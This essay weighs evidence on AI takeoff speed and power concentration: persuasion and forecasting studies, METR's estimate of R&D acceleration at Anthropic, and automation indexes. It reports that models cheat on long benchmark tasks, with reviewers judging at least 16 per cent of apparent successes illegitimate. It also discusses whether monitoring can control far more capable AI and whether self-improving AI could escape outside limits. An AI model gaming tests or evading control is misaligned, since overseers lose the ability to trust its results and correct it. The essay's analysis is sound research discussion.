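*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people at persuasion. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and AISI, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

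The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Another group was made up of the 87 best performers among 1,154 members of the public in a persuasion tournament. All shifts below are in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's advantage over them |
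|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive. The researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and none reached the AI's average.

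Speed seems to account for most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short replies and wait as long as a debater would, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

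In their reasoning for the prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor identify speed as an important human limitation but say it is irrelevant in most areas outside games and a few jobs such as controlling a reactor. Speed mattered a great deal in these conversations, which fits poorly with that reasoning. The experiment stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text, so Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people with simple tools would close the gap.

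However, the experiments don't test the prediction as worded, because someone who changes her mind about a policy is not acting against her own interest. The fourth experiment came closer to testing it. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. On average, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence relative to the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. But the essay had already discounted a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily.

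The prediction about persuasion is therefore still open, partly because it covers only persuading people to act plainly against their own interest. Political campaigns and companies mostly win votes and customers without doing that, so an AI could gain a lot of influence without contradicting the prediction.

The influence also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation. The participants had also agreed to take part for pay, and they did not know their persuaders. To turn this skill into lasting power, someone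 would have to reach people repeatedly and keep their attention.

### Forecasting against people and teams

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants competed on Metaculus, a platform where people forecast real events, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions ranged from whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres to the price of Brent crude oil, so only some were geopolitical.

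The result is weak evidence against the prediction, because the cup's entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and the questions covered only about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen describes such successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

Another Metaculus competition matches the wording better because it compares teams. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The AI team had trailed by about 20 points in the second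 quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

A third comparison supports the same conclusion. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

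Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is relevant to a prediction that mentions teams. The paper adds that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests that the model copied them.

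So far, AI has not clearly outperformed trained teams, so the forecasting prediction stands. But a tie is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that AI is on its way to overtaking people or that both are near the limit of what anyone can foresee. AI may also remain weaker on questions that matter more for decisions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that experts still expected the best people to do better than AI at conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policing would affect crime.

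Even if AI forecasts were only as accurate as human ones, they could change who has access to good forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the firm FutureSearch offers an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. An organisation that could afford one human forecast a month could buy thousands of AI forecasts instead.

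### The case that AI is not normal

Alexander and his colleagues answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They agree that chance limits forecasting but see no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. They argue that the best forecaster in a village will lose to the best in a city. They suggest that someone looking for the upper limit would have chosen professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010, but teams with better methods later did better still.

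Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never treated human ability as fixed. Better data and tools can improve human forecasts, and AI can supply some of them. They claim that enormous amounts of calculation don't help in forecasting as they do in chess, so trained teams with simple tools can reach nearly all the achievable accuracy. This position is clearer, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because the more AI a human team uses, the less we can learn about people from its success.

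The AI Futures Project also thinks the essay looks at the wrong adopters. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but their doctors can already use ChatGPT. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The guide cites a different survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two sides disagree about the present as well as the future, and these surveys don't settle how deeply doctors rely on AI because they asked different questions.

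The objection about early adopters is strongest when applied to AI companies. These companies are lightly regulated, know how to use their own models and can adopt a new one immediately. The AI Futures Project expects them to use AI to improve AI, and then use the resulting superintelligence to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. It names governments and armed forces as the other important adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a significant omission in an argument about power.

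The two sides also disagree about control. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and limited access will be useful while AI is near the human level, but doubts that they will work against something far more capable. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which can keep out petty criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency. Whether the comparison is apt depends on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to escape the limits imposed by the outside world, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it does.

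Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* by oliviahelens, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of moving too quickly from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. Effects may be gradual only at first. The reply grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers it more important to ask whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

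Some of this dispute is over the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the view as allowing for systems much like AGI within a few decades, and says that "normal" would then be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that they expect profound effects. The substantive disagreement is over whether slow institutions can restrain the most capable systems or only the people who use them cautiously.

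### What being ahead is worth

Apart from the two predictions, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives little reason to expect limits on what AI could learn to do. One system could acquire nearly every ability at about the same time, while hospitals and factories took decades to adapt. Their argument bears mainly on the fourth part of the package claim, the lead. If power depends on products, customers, permission and reorganised institutions, a project a year ahead in capability may gain much less than a year's advantage in power, because rivals can catch up while it waits for the world to adapt.

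The Metaculus Cup is a small example of how fast an advantage can spread. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. But Liang built on language models that large companies had already trained at great expense, so his success is better evidence of competition among the models' users than among their makers.

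An ability also gives less power once rivals have it. In the persuasion experiments, AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters. If only one campaign used the AI, it would have that advantage in each conversation, but if its opponent used an equally good AI on the same voters, their effects would roughly cancel out. The companies that supply the AI might still gain. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them.

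## What evidence would tell the views apart

Nobody can yet observe whether one developer will pull far ahead of everyone else, and people who disagree about it expect many of the same things to happen first. On Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what would change his mind, if his theory was wrong, "short of the world actually ending". Hanson pointed to his citation test and to two very large advances in a row.

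Yudkowsky's own theory has the same problem, since he expects the economy to look fairly normal until an AI takes over. More debate is unlikely to settle the matter. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts on AI risk spent months in structured discussion and barely moved closer in their views. But evidence can test forecasts and claims about causes, which were the main sources of disagreement in the podcast interviews.

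### How much an observation should count

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. Suppose someone gives a sudden takeoff a probability of 30 per cent, which is odds of 3 to 7, and then sees something three times as likely if a sudden takeoff is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 9 to 7, or 56 per cent. Even a dramatic observation would leave the odds at 3 to 7 if it was equally likely either way.

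The absence of the observation is also evidence. Suppose it had a 60 per cent chance of appearing by now if a sudden takeoff was coming and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. If it hasn't appeared, someone who started with a 30 per cent estimate of a sudden takeoff should lower it to about 18 per cent. Anyone who would treat a startling new model as confirmation of a sudden takeoff should therefore become a little less confident in one when a release brings only the usual improvement.

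Two independent observations, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, would raise its probability from 30 per cent to 79 per cent. Evidence about AI is rarely that independent. If two capability indexes both rise because they include the same programming tests, the second adds little to the first.

### Rival predictions

The table below reduces the main positions to three: a sudden leap by one project (Yudkowsky and Byrnes), fast, steady progress by many projects (Christiano), and slow or uneven progress (Narayanan and Kapoor, and those who expect weak spots to persist). The predictions follow from these people's arguments, but few of them have committed to every entry.

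| Observation | Sudden leap | Fast steady progress | Slow or uneven progress | Does it separate a leap from fast steady progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in one field improves untrained fields | Widely | Mostly in related fields | Little | Hardly |
| Weak spots, such as poor long-term memory | Last until one discovery removes several | Shrink one after another | Some last for decades | Yes, but late |
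| Leader's margin over its nearest rival | Suddenly grows to years | Stays at months | Stays at months or shrinks | Yes |
| Largest single step | Several years of earlier progress | Months of earlier progress | Months of earlier progress | Yes |
| Research speed-up with a fixed stock of chips | Large, perhaps only after the leap | Large and growing | Small or temporary | No |
| AI research skill runs ahead of other skills | For weeks or months | For months or a few years | For many years | Hardly |
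| Economic growth before the most capable systems | Little change | Clear rise | Little change | Yes |

Strong transfer between fields would be good evidence that superintelligence will be broad rather than a patchwork of narrow systems. But it would be weak evidence about how suddenly superintelligence will arrive, because a method that generalises well could appear in one step or improve over ten releases. A research speed-up would also be weak evidence about suddenness, since AI that improves AI could produce a leap, follow one, or make steady progress faster.

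Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect rapid change, so speed alone wouldn't tell their views apart. Hanson expects it once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to spread across the world instead of being concentrated in one system. A year of very fast progress by five companies would fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

Until a sudden leap happened, the economy would look much the same as it would under slow progress. A year without unusual economic growth is therefore some evidence against Christiano's view, but it doesn't help decide between Yudkowsky's view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. The size of each advance in capabilities and the leading developer's margin over its rivals are better tests, but they may give a clear answer only after a leap has happened.

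### Margins and steps that outsiders can see

On public evidence, the leading companies were close together in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their ratings on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time.

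However, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had grown from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent. Neither comparison measures the kind of lead that matters most, because visitors to Arena judge answers in a chat. A model could be much better at AI research without writing answers they prefer.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A leap in one of those models would not appear on any public leaderboard.

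The same secrecy makes it hard to tell a one-time jump from a change of pace. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Based on the model's score on the company's capability index, a forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, credited Anthropic with about half a year's normal progress in two months. By AI Impacts' formula, the model arrived four months early, far short of the several years that a sudden leap would require. But the post also asks whether Mythos Preview was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

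The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support the first reading, that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. An outsider who saw only the public models and an employee who saw them all could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the same company in the same month.

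### Why time horizons stopped helping

METR's time horizons used to be the clearest public record of how fast AI was improving. The newsletter Understanding AI lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In the newsletter's view, that result did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating.

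Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of frontier public models as 5 to 61 hours. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the range covers 14 months of progress, so METR could not have distinguished a model on the trend from one a year ahead of it.

METR fits a curve to a model's successes on tasks of different lengths. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. This estimate is reliable only if the suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Suppose only six tasks are about as long as a model's true horizon. On average the model will pass three, but by chance it will pass one or none 11 per cent of the time, and five or six another 11 per cent. When a model passes nearly every task, the curve doesn't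 fall to 50 per cent within the data, so METR can give only a lower limit. This happened with Mythos Preview. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that METR put its horizon at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

The obvious remedy is to add new tasks, but Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer ones cost more and more to build and validate. Skilled people must be paid to spend days on each task before a model's result is meaningful. Models also cheat on long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. At that rate, a model that scored 60 per cent on such tasks would have a true score of about 50 per cent.

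The task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time has stayed measurable for longer, because it is much shorter. For the same public models it was about an hour and a half, with a range of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. That range spans about seven months of progress if task length doubles every four months, so a jump equal to several years of progress would still stand out.

Better measurements of AI time horizons would not settle whether AI research can accelerate itself. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing exactly how fast horizons grow removed almost none of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, because efficiency was usually the bottleneck.

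### How much AI research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a direct measure of automation. It rates each kind of research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

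*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and Slack messages for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time but published neither the list nor the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check whether Claude rated itself too highly.

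The index doesn't measure speed. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But collaboration can also save time. If Claude made the work it leads ten times faster, doubled the speed of another 64 per cent by collaborating with people, and left the last 10 per cent unchanged, research would be about 2.2 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but they show that most of the time saved could come from work that people still direct.

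Other company figures give an idea of how much effort fails to turn into progress. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Code commits per engineer rose about fivefold in six months, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, which adds that more code is not necessarily better code.

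Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to the company's study of its own workplace. This supports skeptics who say that human attention limits the speed-up. But the same agents could work up to five times as long if they never had to wait, so a model that needed much less supervision might greatly increase the amount of research done without being much cleverer.

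The workplace study also found that Anthropic's lawyers were processing more contracts and its accounts staff more invoices. Skill at AI research has evidently not developed in isolation. But these counts cover routine work and don't show that Claude is catching up with the best lawyers as fast as with programmers.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside study of acceleration. A METR team worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

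The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and its card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

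The result depends a good deal on method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration is an illusion, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae adds that progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period, and that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check.

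METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If AI caused 80 per cent of an increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate of progress, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

An explosion requires research to speed up with a fixed stock of chips. This case does not yet meet that condition, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing, even if the growth had not accelerated, and the company had tripled in size within a year. A single doubling of pace also doesn't show that the pace will double again. If AI assistance makes researchers twice as productive and then stops improving, progress will remain at twice the old rate.

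The result should still change some minds. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Suppose someone began with probabilities of 20 per cent for a sudden leap, 40 for fast steady progress and 40 for slow progress, and judged METR's result three times as likely under either fast view as under slow progress. The new probabilities would be 27, 55 and 18 per cent. A sudden leap would become more likely, but fast steady progress would still be twice as likely.

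METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. thezvi goes further, arguing that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated the automation index to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The index has values for only two dates, 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through them reaches 100 per cent in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 92 per cent in February 2027, and a curve that levels off at 40 per cent would also fit.

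### Who measured, and with what interest

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept free use of the companies' models and depends on their goodwill for access. It still criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

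Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

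Anthropic has conflicting interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like the idea of a product that builds its own successor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid automation makes that call more urgent. But a high figure also invites regulation and questions about the company's own safety commitments.

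OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

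Kirgis and colleagues, who work outside the AI companies, tested the harder parts of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic has since released better models, but the outcome fits an uneven profile in which AI can carry out a study before it can judge its quality.

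Outside measurements of general capability also show an acceleration, but AI's contribution to research did not necessarily cause it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures and tested which curve best predicted held-out results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress for a while even if AI is not speeding up research.

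Different indexes also weight skills differently. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the high end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely for signs of feedback, since programming matters more to AI research. But this emphasis on programming makes the index a poor guide to whether all abilities are accelerating together. A rise in Anthropic's index without a similar rise in Epoch's would suggest that research skills were improving faster than other abilities.

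A more direct test would measure how much faster research goes when the AI that assists it gets slightly better, a kind of ratio economists call an elasticity. Tadepalli writes that Tom Cunningham and colleagues have proposed measuring such elasticities directly, which requires fewer assumptions than his own model but makes less use of historical data. A laboratory could give some teams an older model and similar teams a newer one, with equal computing budgets, and compare their discoveries. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the effect was growing.

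### Forecasts of different things

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. For example, the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of every occupation until 2116. The report attributes the difference partly to the time that economic deployment takes. But both survey questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so much of the 69-year gap must come from people answering differently when asked about tasks than when asked about jobs.

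The Forecasting Research Institute's definition for its expert panel requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus asks about specific tests that a single system must pass.

| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system", with harder tests that include robotics | October 2032 |
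| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |

The institute's date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who accepted both estimates would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent.

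The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will first become able to replace a company's programmers, then its researchers, and finally become superintelligent. In its scenario *AI 2027*, superhuman programmers arrive in March 2027. thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of that scenario. Even if he is right, the institute's experts could be right about 2050, as long as skill at AI research did not soon bring superhuman skill in law, management and every other office job. The two groups disagree most about what happens after research is automated, and no measurement of Anthropic's pace so far is direct evidence about that.

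Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider. They suggest two: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and automation of more than half of AI research. METR's present tasks are too short to detect the first. The second depends on what counts as research that AI has "substantially automated", the RAND report's phrase. Anthropic passed the mark before September 2026, with more than 90 per cent, if work at AL3 counts, but was only about halfway there if the work must be at AL4. A government that adopted this test would have to choose the level before the next figures came out.
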